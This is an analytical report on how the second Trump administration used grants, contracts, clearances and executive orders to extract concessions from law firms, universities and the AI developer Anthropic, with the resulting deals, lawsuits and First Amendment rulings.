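# How law firms, universities, media and technology companies accommodated the second Trump administration, and what it implies for AI developers

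## How federal powers become bargaining tools

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has used federal powers to obtain concessions from private institutions, including law firms, universities, media and technology companies, and AI developers. Officials have cancelled grants, withdrawn security clearances and barred companies from government work, then offered relief to institutions that paid or changed their policies. Some institutions agreed, some went to court, and some made concessions before officials asked. An accommodation is any concession an institution makes to win the administration's favour or avoid its sanctions, whether or not officials demanded it. The government's method is transactional executive power, in which the president uses discretionary powers to bargain with institutions one at a time instead of applying a general rule to all of them. By late November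 2025, Reuters had counted 470 people, organisations and institutions that Trump had targeted for retribution.

Trump took office on 20 January 2025. In March he began signing executive orders against individual law firms, and his administration cancelled $400 million of Columbia University's federal funding. Columbia settled on 23 July. AI developers came under direct pressure later. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two such limits, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that the company would be excluded from government work. A federal judge in California ruled against those measures on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals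 court in Washington upheld a parallel Pentagon designation under a different statute, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What officials have to trade

An official has something to trade whenever the law lets them say either yes or no. A clerk who handles state pensions has nothing to trade, because a retired worker who meets the conditions is entitled to the money. A university applying for a research grant can demand very little, since the agency chooses among applicants. Much of what large institutions need from the federal government depends on this kind of discretion.

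| Power | What officials decide | What an institution stands to gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive orders | How agencies treat a named institution, within existing law | Several of the benefits below at once |
| Grants | Which projects to fund, suspend or end | Research money and the staff who depend on it |
| Procurement | Which suppliers to use or exclude | Contracts, and work for other contractors |
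| Merger and broadcast approvals | Whether a merger harms competition; whether a licence transfer serves the public interest | A transaction that may collapse if approval comes late |
| Tariffs | Rates on imports, and who gets an exemption | The cost of parts and finished goods |
| Export licences | Which foreign buyers may receive controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips | Access to a foreign market |
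| Investigations | Whom to investigate, and when to stop | Legal costs, bad publicity and possible penalties |
| Security clearances | Who may see classified information | The ability to do classified work at all |

An executive order mostly combines the other powers. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the law-firm orders as attempts to strip lawyers of clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts. Agencies can also act together without an order. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, pointed out in Balkinization's *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025) that the White House, the education and health departments and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, jointly produced the Columbia agreement with some help from the Justice Department. An institution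 that might have held out against any one of them had to deal with all of them at once.

Officials can often put pressure on an organization by delaying a decision, without having to win a legal argument. A laboratory has to pay its researchers while an agency reconsiders a grant, and a merger agreement usually has a date after which either party may withdraw. Officials can also ask for things unrelated to the power they are using. A company that needs merger approval by a fixed date may find it easier to change its hiring policy than to argue that the policy is irrelevant to competition under merger law.

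### Deals, settlements and lawsuits

A pre-emptive deal is an agreement that an institution makes before the government has imposed any formal sanction. Yale was considering such a deal in mid-2026, when the press reported that it was negotiating with the administration over alleged discrimination in admissions. *Analysis of Potential Trump-Yale Deal* (Mayeri and Shanor, 2026), a letter to the university's president from two legal scholars and Yale alumni, opposes the deal but recognises the appeal of a settlement that might ward off attacks. Such a settlement lets the institution avoid the sanction altogether. But it is hard to judge how much to concede, because officials have not yet done anything that a court could review, and the threatened action might have turned out to be unlawful.

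When an institution settles after sanctions begin, it is trying to recover something it has already started to lose. Columbia agreed to pay $221 million and make a list of policy changes, and in return it regained its eligibility for federal research money. Once sanctioned, an institution usually also has a legal claim against the government, which it gives up by settling.

An institution that sues can have a judge rule on the sanction itself. Four of the targeted law firms sued, and all four won in district court, according to States United. The Justice Department appealed, and the appeals court did not hear argument until 14 May 2026, more than a year after the first order (Morgan 2026). Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, had filed a brief supporting the firms. A lawsuit also covers only the sanction it challenges, so officials keep all their other powers over the institution.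 Some institutions have sued and negotiated at the same time. Harvard, for example, sued in 2025 and kept negotiating for months.

### Bargaining and rule-based enforcement

The contrast with ordinary regulation is clearest in civil rights law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Agencies fill in the detail through rules that the public can comment on. Before cutting off money, an agency must seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing, make a finding on the record and report to Congress. The process is slow, and every university can read the same rules in advance.

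Under a deal, officials skip the general standard and negotiate terms with each institution separately. Verfassungsblog's *Bullying Universities* (2025) says the terms can be far more detailed and intrusive than any general rule would permit. Pozen, who gives the fullest critical account of the method, calls it "regulation by deal". He acknowledges that the Obama administration had already begun to rely on informal guidance letters in place of formal rules, which drew complaints from the right, and that by 2024 some on the left were making the same complaint about the Biden administration. But those letters go to the whole sector and are not binding, whereas the deals bind the institutions that sign them. Officials reach the deals in private, after cutting or threatening an institution's funds, with no established legal process beforehand. Pozen thinks this makes the deals opaque, hard to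 predict, open to favouritism and corruption, and only loosely connected to the laws Congress has passed.

Pozen also accuses the government of extortion, and means it fairly literally. The government cut off Columbia's money without following the statutory steps, then restored it in exchange for concessions. As of July 2025, he knew of no lawyer outside the government who had tried to defend the cutoff as legal. He allows that regulation by deal can be useful when the executive urgently needs to work with particular firms, has authority from Congress, and has good reason to think that unpredictability will improve behaviour. He writes that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 arguably met those conditions, but that the disputes over campuses do not.

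Dorf on Law's *How Bad is the Columbia Settlement Agreement?* (2025) observes that none of the departments whose leaders signed the agreement has legal authority to fine an institution for violating Title VI. The administration therefore obtained a payment through bargaining that it could not have obtained by proving its case.

The administration describes all this as long-overdue enforcement. It says that elite universities failed to protect Jewish students and favoured some racial groups in hiring and admissions under the name of diversity, and that taxpayers should not have to finance either. May Mailman, who helped to direct the campaign from the White House, defended the payments by arguing that the public and other universities might take a settlement less seriously if it did not include a fine (Jewish Insider, 2025). On security, the administration appeals to its authority. Justice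 Department lawyers defend the withdrawal of lawyers' clearances as a constitutionally protected exercise of presidential power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*, and Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

Parts of the administration's case may well be right about the institutions, but it mostly doesn't answer the objection that a university is entitled to a hearing even if it has broken civil rights law. Mailman even helps the critics by explaining the fine as a message to universities that had not signed anything. Price, in *Constitutional Polarization and the Columbia Settlement*, agrees that the administration ignored limits on civil rights enforcement but thinks the critics' story is incomplete. He also sees the episode as a symptom of constitutional polarisation, the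 growing disagreement between the two political camps over what the Constitution requires. If he is right, a later administration of the other party would have its own reasons to use the same method.

### What the law forbids

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and association against the government, and several doctrines based on it limit this kind of bargaining. The most direct is the rule against retaliation, which bars officials from penalising someone for protected speech or association. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling for Anthropic, sets out the test. The plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the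 response. Officials must then prove that they would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that they could have.

Most of these cases therefore depend on the government's motive. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, describes Anthropic's claim that it was punished for publicly expressing its views on safety and for sticking to them. The two grounds are hard to separate, and a government that objects only to a company sticking to its views can say it is reacting to a business decision. Judges look at timing and officials' own statements, and this administration has often announced its sanctions on social media along with its opinion of the target.

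The government has more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. Courts then weigh its interest in running its operations against the speaker's interest in speaking. The Supreme Court established this test in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) and later extended it to contractors. The California court held that this more lenient test covers decisions such as ending a contract or declining to award one, but not a ban that reaches every federal agency and a contractor's unrelated business.

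An unconstitutional condition requires someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a government benefit. Such conditions are forbidden even where nobody is entitled to the benefit, so the rule matters for grants and contracts. They are hard to distinguish from ordinary descriptions of what the government is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money supports but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A brief for Anthropic from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) similarly argued that the Pentagon had imposed conditions outside the relevant contracting.

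Officials can also put pressure on a target through the companies it does business with. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided unanimously on 30 May 2024. Maria Vullo, as New York's superintendent of financial services, could investigate and penalise insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting she told one insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled before this account had been tested against evidence, and held that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may criticise a group as forcefully as they like and urge others to shun it, but may not use state power to punish or suppress its views. To distinguish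 persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Court added that an inducement can be as coercive as a threat, which applies directly to bargaining.

All of these protections weaken when the government invokes national security, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who have more information and who answer for the consequences. Supreme Court precedent on deference is mixed. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries on their stated security rationale, despite the president's remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because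 the record showed that the reason was contrived. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes reconciling the two rulings by having courts defer to officials' expertise but not to pretextual reasons.

The two Anthropic rulings of 2026 show how much can depend on whether a court accepts the government's stated security fears. The California court agreed that the government is owed deference on security, but it compared officials' stated fear of sabotage with their actions and concluded that they did not really have that fear. The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The cases concerned different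 statutes, so both rulings can legally stand. Any further appeal would end at the Supreme Court, whose decisions this year significantly expanded presidential authority, according to Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court*.

### Safety positions

Unlike law firms and broadcasters, AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), have safety positions at stake in these disputes. A safety position is a developer's stance on limiting the risks of AI, such as a restriction on use, a delayed release, a published finding about a danger, or support for regulation.

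Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved both contract terms and public advocacy. The company's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

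A usage restriction is harder to classify as speech under the First Amendment than an essay is, and the government argued that its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms involved no speech at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. It held that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of public concern when it told the Pentagon and the public what its limits were and why. The court also treated as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. On that reasoning, the government may respond to a developer's restriction by buying from someone else, but it may not punish the developer for stating and defending the restriction.

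## Law firms: executive orders, nine deals and four lawsuits

Large law firms were among the first private institutions that the second Trump administration sanctioned by name. On 25 February 2025 Trump told agencies to suspend the security clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him. Between 6 March and 9 April he signed executive orders against five other firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Paul Weiss made a deal within a week, and the other four sued. Eight more firms made deals without receiving an order. Because the government threatened similar businesses with almost the same sanction within five weeks, law firms allow a fairer comparison between settling and suing than any other group does.

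In each order, Trump set out a grievance against the firm. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and helped commission the Steele dossier, a collection of allegations about Trump's ties to Russia. Mark Pomerantz, formerly of Paul Weiss, had worked on New York's criminal investigation of Trump. Jenner & Block and WilmerHale had employed members of the team that investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The team's leader, Robert Mueller, had worked at WilmerHale. Susman Godfrey had represented Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, in lawsuits over false claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump also attacked the firms' diversity programmes as racial discrimination. He said he was fighting back against firms that "weaponize" the justice system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms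 Targeted in Orders*.

### How an order reaches a firm's clients

The order against Perkins Coie, signed on 6 March, set the pattern for the later ones. One clause required agencies to suspend any security clearances held by the firm's employees, pending a review. A lawyer without a clearance cannot read classified evidence, which rules out some work for defence contractors and defendants in national security cases. Few lawyers at a general commercial firm hold a clearance, so this clause does limited damage by itself.

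Another clause directed agencies to restrict the firm's access to federal buildings and its dealings with officials where these might conflict with the national interest. Large firms spend much of their time meeting regulators and prosecutors on behalf of clients, so a client under investigation has little reason to hire a lawyer who is barred from government buildings. The order also directed agencies not to hire the firm's lawyers without a waiver, which makes the firm less attractive to young lawyers who hope to spend part of their careers in government.

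The contracting clause was the most dangerous because, while law firms seldom sell much to the government themselves, many of their clients do. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* explains that the orders sought to make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms. The Perkins Coie order required contractors to disclose any business with the firm, even if it was unrelated to the government contract. Agencies then had to review the contracts of those that disclosed such business and, as far as the law allowed, end any contract on which the firm had worked.

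A company that builds engines for the Air Force might use Perkins Coie in a dispute over a warehouse lease. Under the order, it would have to tell the Pentagon that it uses the firm, and an official would then review its engine contract. The company could replace its property lawyer within days, but it could not replace the Air Force as a customer. Even if its managers expect a court to strike down the order as unlawful, they may still move the work, because they gain almost nothing by waiting. Perkins Coie told the court that its fifteen largest clients, which provided nearly a quarter of its revenue, all held or competed for government contracts.

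An order can therefore harm a firm before any official enforces it. One day after Trump signed the order against WilmerHale, Judge Richard Leon, who heard the firm's case, wrote that the firm "faces crippling losses and its very survival is at stake".

Firms that had not received an order also had reason to worry. On 17 March the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, wrote to twenty large firms demanding information about their diversity practices. On 22 March Trump told the attorney general to seek out lawyers who brought "frivolous" cases against the government, and listed the loss of clearances and contracts among the possible penalties.

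### Paul Weiss and the eight firms that followed

Trump signed the order against Paul Weiss on 14 March 2025. Five days later the firm told a judge in New Jersey that a client had dismissed it because of the order. Brad Karp, then the firm's chair, later told his staff that a court victory would not have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favour with the administration.

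Emails that the Justice Department later handed over in court show how the White House lifted the order. Edwards (2026), in *Karoline Leavitt smear lands Trump in hot water*, quotes a 19 March message from May Mailman, the White House strategist who also defended the fines on universities: "Per POTUS, this EO needs to be ready now." Later that night she circulated Paul Weiss's draft statement, in which Karp said the firm was "gratified". She added that Perkins Coie, which had already sued, was "welcome to come make commitments too".

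Trump announced the deal on 20 March and revoked the order the next day. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work during Trump's term for causes such as helping veterans, fairness in the justice system and combating antisemitism. According to the revoking order, the firm also agreed to hire on merit instead of pursuing diversity goals, agreed to be politically neutral in choosing clients, and acknowledged wrongdoing by Pomerantz. Pomerantz replied that he had done nothing wrong.

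Eight firms followed within about three weeks.

| Firm | Date of deal in 2025 | Free legal work promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Weiss | 20 March | $40 million |
| Skadden | 28 March | $100 million |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | 1 April | $100 million |
| Milbank | 2 April | $100 million |
| Kirkland & Ellis | 11 April | $125 million |
| Latham & Watkins | 11 April | $125 million |
| A&O Shearman | 11 April | $125 million |
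| Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | 11 April | $125 million |
| Cadwalader | 11 April | $100 million |
| **Total** | | **$940 million** |

These eight deals were pre-emptive, although six of the firms had received the EEOC's letter. Oddly, Paul Weiss, the only one of the nine firms that Trump had sanctioned, promised the least, and the firms that waited longest mostly promised the most. No published formula explains the amounts. The simplest explanation is that each deal became the starting point for the next negotiation, though the firms' sizes may have mattered too.

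The sums look smaller when compared with the firms' income. Kirkland & Ellis took in about $8.8 billion in 2024, so its entire pledge was less than 1.5 per cent of that year's revenue, and it would be provided in lawyers' time instead of cash. The promises about whom to represent and how to hire could matter more than the sums pledged.

### What the firms owe

Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, negotiated the deals although he was not a government employee, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The public knows the terms mainly from statements by the president and the firms. Skadden's deal commits it to causes "that the President and Skadden both support", which seems to give each side a veto. Milbank promised to take cases across "the full political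 spectrum".

The firms have read these terms narrowly. In letters to Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, they said they were still free to choose their own clients and cases. The two lawmakers called the early replies inadequate and worried that the firms were hiding details.

Trump has interpreted the terms much more broadly. In April 2025 he talked about using the firms to negotiate trade agreements and help coal companies with leases. On 28 April he ordered the attorney general to arrange legal help, including pro bono work by private firms, for police officers who had unjustly incurred legal costs for their conduct on duty. Eight of the nine deals mention law enforcement, so some lawyers concluded that the firms would soon defend officers in civil rights cases.

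There is little evidence about the work the firms have done. In *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, which is sharply critical of the firms that settled, Masnick (2026) recalls talk in 2025 that Epshteyn had tried to get them to help negotiate Trump's trade deals. Masnick found it unclear whether anything came of that effort, or whether the firms had done much of the work they promised for the president's causes.

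The vagueness has helped both sides. A managing partner can tell staff that little has changed, while the president can keep proposing new tasks. But the deals provide no neutral party to settle disputes over what a firm owes. The president can respond to a disagreement with a new executive order, while the firm can respond only by suing, which it settled to avoid. A merger has already raised the question of who is bound. Cadwalader has combined with Hogan Lovells, which had made no deal, and Masnick notes that Hogan Lovells says Cadwalader's promises do not apply to the merged firm.

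### Four rulings against the orders

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey each sued in the federal district court in Washington, quickly obtained a temporary order blocking at least part of the sanctions, and then won a permanent injunction. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for Perkins Coie on 2 May 2025, Judge John Bates for Jenner & Block on 23 May, Judge Leon for WilmerHale on 27 May and Judge Loren AliKhan for Susman Godfrey on 27 June. George W. Bush had appointed Bates and Leon, so the firms won before Republican appointees as well as Democratic ones.

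According to Practice Source, the government argued that a president may decide whom to trust with the nation's secrets, and that the orders responded to his concerns about these firms. This is a serious argument about clearances but a much weaker defence of the other clauses, since a firm's work on a client's warehouse lease has no obvious connection with secrets.

First Amendment retaliation was central to the rulings, and the orders themselves supplied much of the evidence of motive. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Bates wrote that the order "makes no bones about why it chose its target" and explained that Trump had picked the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. In most retaliation cases, plaintiffs have to infer the motive from timing or stray remarks, but here the president had stated his reasons in the order. Bates also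 thought the order did wider harm, because an administration that frightens lawyers away from representing its opponents faces fewer court challenges.

The firms also won on other constitutional grounds. Howell held that the order against Perkins Coie violated the Fifth Amendment right to due process, because the government had punished the firm without notice or a chance to respond. She also held that it violated the Sixth Amendment, which gives criminal defendants a right to counsel. A defence lawyer who cannot enter a federal building or talk to prosecutors cannot do the job, so the client is harmed by the president's dispute with the firm.

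Howell used the Paul Weiss deal as evidence against the government. Officials had described Paul Weiss as a security risk on 14 March and withdrew the description a week later, in return for free legal work and changes in its hiring. These concessions had nothing to do with protecting secrets. She concluded that national security was not a plausible explanation for the orders. Any deal to lift a sanction shows that it is negotiable, which undermines the official reason for imposing it on others.

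The firms that sued still suffered some losses. In May 2025 it emerged that the government had suspended the security clearances of one lawyer at Jenner & Block and two at WilmerHale. The final injunctions went further than the temporary ones and restored the clearances. The appeals court later had the most difficulty with that part of the rulings.

### The appeal

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. A government shutdown delayed the appeals for a month in autumn 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*, and in November the department replaced the lawyer defending the orders. His successor, Abhishek Kambli, told the court on 2 March 2026 that the government would drop the appeals, which would have let the firms' four victories stand. Within 24 hours he reversed course, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders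 After Reversal*. Trump had reportedly not approved the withdrawal. Two weeks later the court let the appeals continue.

The episode looks more like a disagreement between the department's lawyers and the president than a strategy of delay, which would not explain why the department tried to end the case. The lawyers seem to have thought the case was not worth pursuing. Delay does help the government, though, because other firms can't be sure that the orders are unlawful until the appeal is over. Lauren Stiller Rikleen, whose group Lawyers Defending American Democracy had filed a brief in the case, told the International Bar Association that Trump has always used time to his advantage in litigation.

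In the revived brief, Kambli said that the appeal was not about "the sanctity of the American law firm" and accused the lower courts of encroaching on presidential power. Above the Law, a legal news site hostile to the deals, reports that the department also cited the nine settlements as proof that the policy worked. If so, the argument was risky. It may show that the orders achieved something, but it also supports the firms' claim that the orders were meant to make the whole profession more compliant.

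Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judges Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao heard the case on 14 May, together with that of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer whose security clearance Trump had revoked in March 2025. Barack Obama appointed Srinivasan and Pillard; Rao worked in the first Trump administration before Trump made her a judge. The court had scheduled 40 minutes, but the argument lasted about two hours, much of it about clearances, according to Morgan. All three judges asked about the lower courts' decision to restore the firms' clearances.

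The government's lawyer said that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason were the holder's race or religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. The position has some basis in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should normally leave the judgement to the executive. But *Egan* involved an employee with a criminal record whom the Navy had judged a risk, not a president who had openly given a political reason.

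By early December 2026 the court had not ruled. It could split the orders, upholding the injunctions against the clauses on contracts, buildings and hiring while leaving security clearances to the president. That would be close to a full victory for most commercial firms, because the contracting clause is the one that frightens clients away. It would be much worse for lawyers like Zaid, whose practice depends on classified material. Future presidents would also know that they could revoke clearances without having to defend their motives.

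### The Bar Association's lawsuit and the July subpoenas

The four firms' victories protect only those firms. The American Bar Association (ABA), the country's main professional body for lawyers, therefore filed a broader lawsuit on 16 June 2025. It alleges that the orders and deals formed a single "law firm intimidation policy" that threatens its members generally. Susman Godfrey represents the ABA.

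The government replied that the ABA had no standing to sue, because its complaint did not make a credible case that such a policy endangered its members, and because any danger was over by June 2025. Judge Amir Ali rejected that argument on 31 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *ABA's Trump 'Law Firm Intimidation' Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026) reports that he found the ABA had plausibly alleged a realistic threat of sanctions and adequately alleged that the orders and deals had chilled free speech. The ABA could then collect evidence about who had designed the policy, and it asked the White House for its communications with Epshteyn and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who had publicly praised the deals.

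The Justice Department asked Ali to block the requests. It also issued its own subpoenas to fourteen law firms on 1 July. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals* lists the nine that had settled, the four that had sued, and Covington & Burling. The department demanded every communication involving Epshteyn since 20 January 2025, records of how the firms had negotiated and carried out their deals, and related social media posts and direct messages. The firms had until 16 July to respond. Further subpoenas summoned the firms' leaders to testify under oath on 3 August.

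The department says it only wants the ABA to get the information from its own members instead of from a presidential adviser. Some of the firms' lawyers suspect the department hoped the firms would press the ABA to drop the case. Above the Law finds this theory weak, because the ABA has little reason to listen to firms whose deals it is attacking. Others were puzzled that the department would draw more attention to Epshteyn. During the 2024 transition, he was accused of asking would-be appointees for payments, which he denied.

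Whatever the motive, the demands were hardest on the firms that had settled. A firm that had already beaten the government in court could oppose a subpoena in the ordinary way. Some of the settling firms feared that objecting would bring an executive order, according to people who spoke to the New York Times. They hired Washington lawyers for advice. Their deals had ended or prevented one sanction but had not limited the president's power to impose another.

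On 17 July the department also asked Ali to disqualify Susman Godfrey from the case, arguing that a firm cannot act as both advocate and witness. It accused the firm of breaking the ABA's own model rules of conduct, Law&Crime (2026) reports.

The White House has resisted naming the people who worked on the orders. On 3 August Ali told it to identify them or explain why their names were privileged. Gary Lawkowski, a deputy counsel to the president, claimed privilege and warned that disclosure would discourage candid advice, according to Law&Crime's *White House lawyer tells judge American Bar Association can't discover* (2026). The ABA replied that the White House gives Congress a list of its staff every year and has itself publicised some advisers' work on the orders. Law&Crime's *American Bar Association wonders if Trump has 'secret group of advisors'* (2026) reports that the ABA asked whether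 Trump had a "secret group of advisors". In October the ABA told the judge that Epshteyn was evading its subpoenas and asked permission to serve him by other means, according to Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says*.

On 16 November Ali ordered the White House to produce records or formally claim privilege over them. The order covers its correspondence with the firms Trump had sanctioned and those that settled, as well as records of the deals, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper that carried the Reuters report. He refused some of the ABA's requests for now. Edwards adds that Ali limited the email search to the period from 13 February to 18 April 2025 and accepted that many of the records might be privileged. Ali wrote that drafts of the executive orders "may shed light on the government's motivation".

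Officials' boasts have helped the ABA's case proceed. In April 2025 Karoline Leavitt, then the White House press secretary, told the Wall Street Journal that the president's "policy team" was carrying out his directive to hold large law firms accountable, and called the strategy "tremendously successful". Ali cited the remark when he refused to dismiss the case, and quoted it again in November to define what the White House must search for. The government denies in court that any such coordinated policy existed, and has declined to say who was on the team.

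### Clients, partners and public-interest work

David Lat, a legal commentator who founded Above the Law, said on a podcast in mid-2026 that things had not turned out that poorly for the firms that settled. He has a reasonable case, because the firms kept their access to the government and most of their clients, and they may have done little of the work they promised. Masnick's answer is to wait a few months. Lat was speaking before the public learned of the subpoenas, which are the best evidence so far that a deal does not end the government's demands.

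Settling cost the firms some business. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal counted at least eleven large companies that were taking work away from firms that had settled, or were giving or planning to give more to firms that had resisted. A client may reasonably wonder whether a firm that would not fight the government for itself will do so for a client. But eleven companies is a small number compared with the client list of a firm like Kirkland, and a general counsel's complaint does not always lead to lost revenue.

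Paul Weiss lost several prominent partners. Karen Dunn, Jeannie Rhee and two other litigators left in May 2025 to start their own firm, and Damian Williams, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, moved to Jenner & Block soon afterwards. None of them publicly blamed the deal. Brenna Frey, a senior associate at Skadden, publicly resigned over her firm's deal. Karp stepped down as chair of Paul Weiss in February 2026, but that followed revelations about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

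The firms that sued stayed in business too. Perkins Coie merged with another large firm, Ashurst, while the appeal was still open. It had promised the government nothing, though it had to bear the cost and uncertainty of a long lawsuit.

People and groups that want to challenge the government have probably lost more than the firms have. Large firms traditionally do much of the free legal work in complicated civil liberties and immigration cases. Lat himself has reported that these firms are mostly absent from the many lawsuits against Trump's policies. In March 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that other firms were struggling to cover the public-interest work that Paul Weiss no longer did.

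It is hard to say how much of this retreat comes from the deals, since firms that never signed one have also become cautious. Some firms that signed deals have still opposed the administration. Skadden and Milbank had joined challenges to it by July 2025, and that November a Milbank partner, Neal Katyal, argued against Trump's tariffs before the Supreme Court. But the tariff case had paying business interests behind it, which a detained immigrant's case usually lacks. Small firms have taken on an outsize share of the cases against the administration, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*, partly because they fear retribution less. But they have far fewer lawyers to put on each case.

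## Universities: frozen research money and negotiated settlements

The executive orders hurt law firms mainly by frightening their clients. Research universities were easier to pressure because the federal government pays for more than half of their research. Between March and August 2025, the administration cancelled or froze funding at Columbia, Penn, Harvard, Brown, Cornell, Northwestern and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), among others. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025), which keeps a running count, lists seven universities that had settled by October 2026. Harvard sued and won, but the government has appealed.

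### How an investigation becomes a freeze

Civil rights officials can investigate a university after a complaint or on their own initiative. Title VI does not mention religion, but it covers Jewish students harassed because of their ancestry or a connection to Israel. A university is liable for harassment by its students only if it shows deliberate indifference, meaning that it knew about the harassment and responded in a clearly unreasonable way. The harassment must also be bad enough to deny students equal access to their education. Officials set out this test in the notice of violation that HHS, the federal health department, sent to Columbia in May 2025.

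Officials who find a violation and cannot get the university to comply voluntarily may ask the Justice Department to sue, or they may begin proceedings to end its funding. Title VI requires them to hold a hearing, report to Congress and then wait thirty days before cutting any money. The agency may cut funding only for the programme in which it found discrimination. Harassment in a history department would not by itself allow the government to stop paying for cancer research at the medical school.

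Officials began cutting Columbia's funding before HHS announced its finding that the university had broken the law. Three agencies announced a review of Columbia's grants and contracts on 3 March 2025 and began cancelling grants on 7 March, according to Waugh's (2025) chronology in *United States Investigation of Columbia University*. HHS announced its finding on 22 May, almost eleven weeks later. By then Columbia had already made one set of concessions and was negotiating over another.

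The administration could point to evidence of antisemitism. HHS's notice describes a cleaner who reported finding swastikas on classroom blackboards night after night, and who had no reason to believe that Columbia ever investigated. It also cites a student newspaper that interviewed more than fifty Jewish students in late 2023, 34 of whom said they felt unsafe on campus. Columbia's task force found that Jewish students had faced verbal abuse, ostracism and classroom humiliation during the protests of spring 2024, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Protest leaders said they were criticising Israel's government and its war in Gaza, and some Jewish students had joined the protests.

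The same notice records that within five weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Columbia had tightened its rules on events, set up the task force and suspended two pro-Palestinian groups. A hearing might have settled whether this response was weak enough to be unlawful, but Columbia never had one.

Officials also accused universities of racial discrimination. In 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious admissions in a case involving Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and the administration suspected elite universities of evading the ruling. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Columbia deal combines this complaint with the one about antisemitism.

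### Why a research university cannot wait

Most federal research grants reimburse universities after they have paid their scientists and suppliers. If the agency stops paying, the university still owes the salaries and still has to look after laboratory animals and patients in clinical trials. Northwestern chose to keep its research going with its own money. Its interim president, Henry Bienen, put the cost at about $40 million a month, according to NPR's *Trump has sued universities for billions. Here's what the strategy tells us*. The $75 million Northwestern eventually agreed to pay the government was less than two months of that expense.

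A large endowment helps less than its size suggests, because donors have reserved much of the money for particular purposes. Some losses are permanent. A scientist who cannot pay a research team may take a job elsewhere, and researchers running a long-term study of patients cannot go back and collect the measurements they missed.

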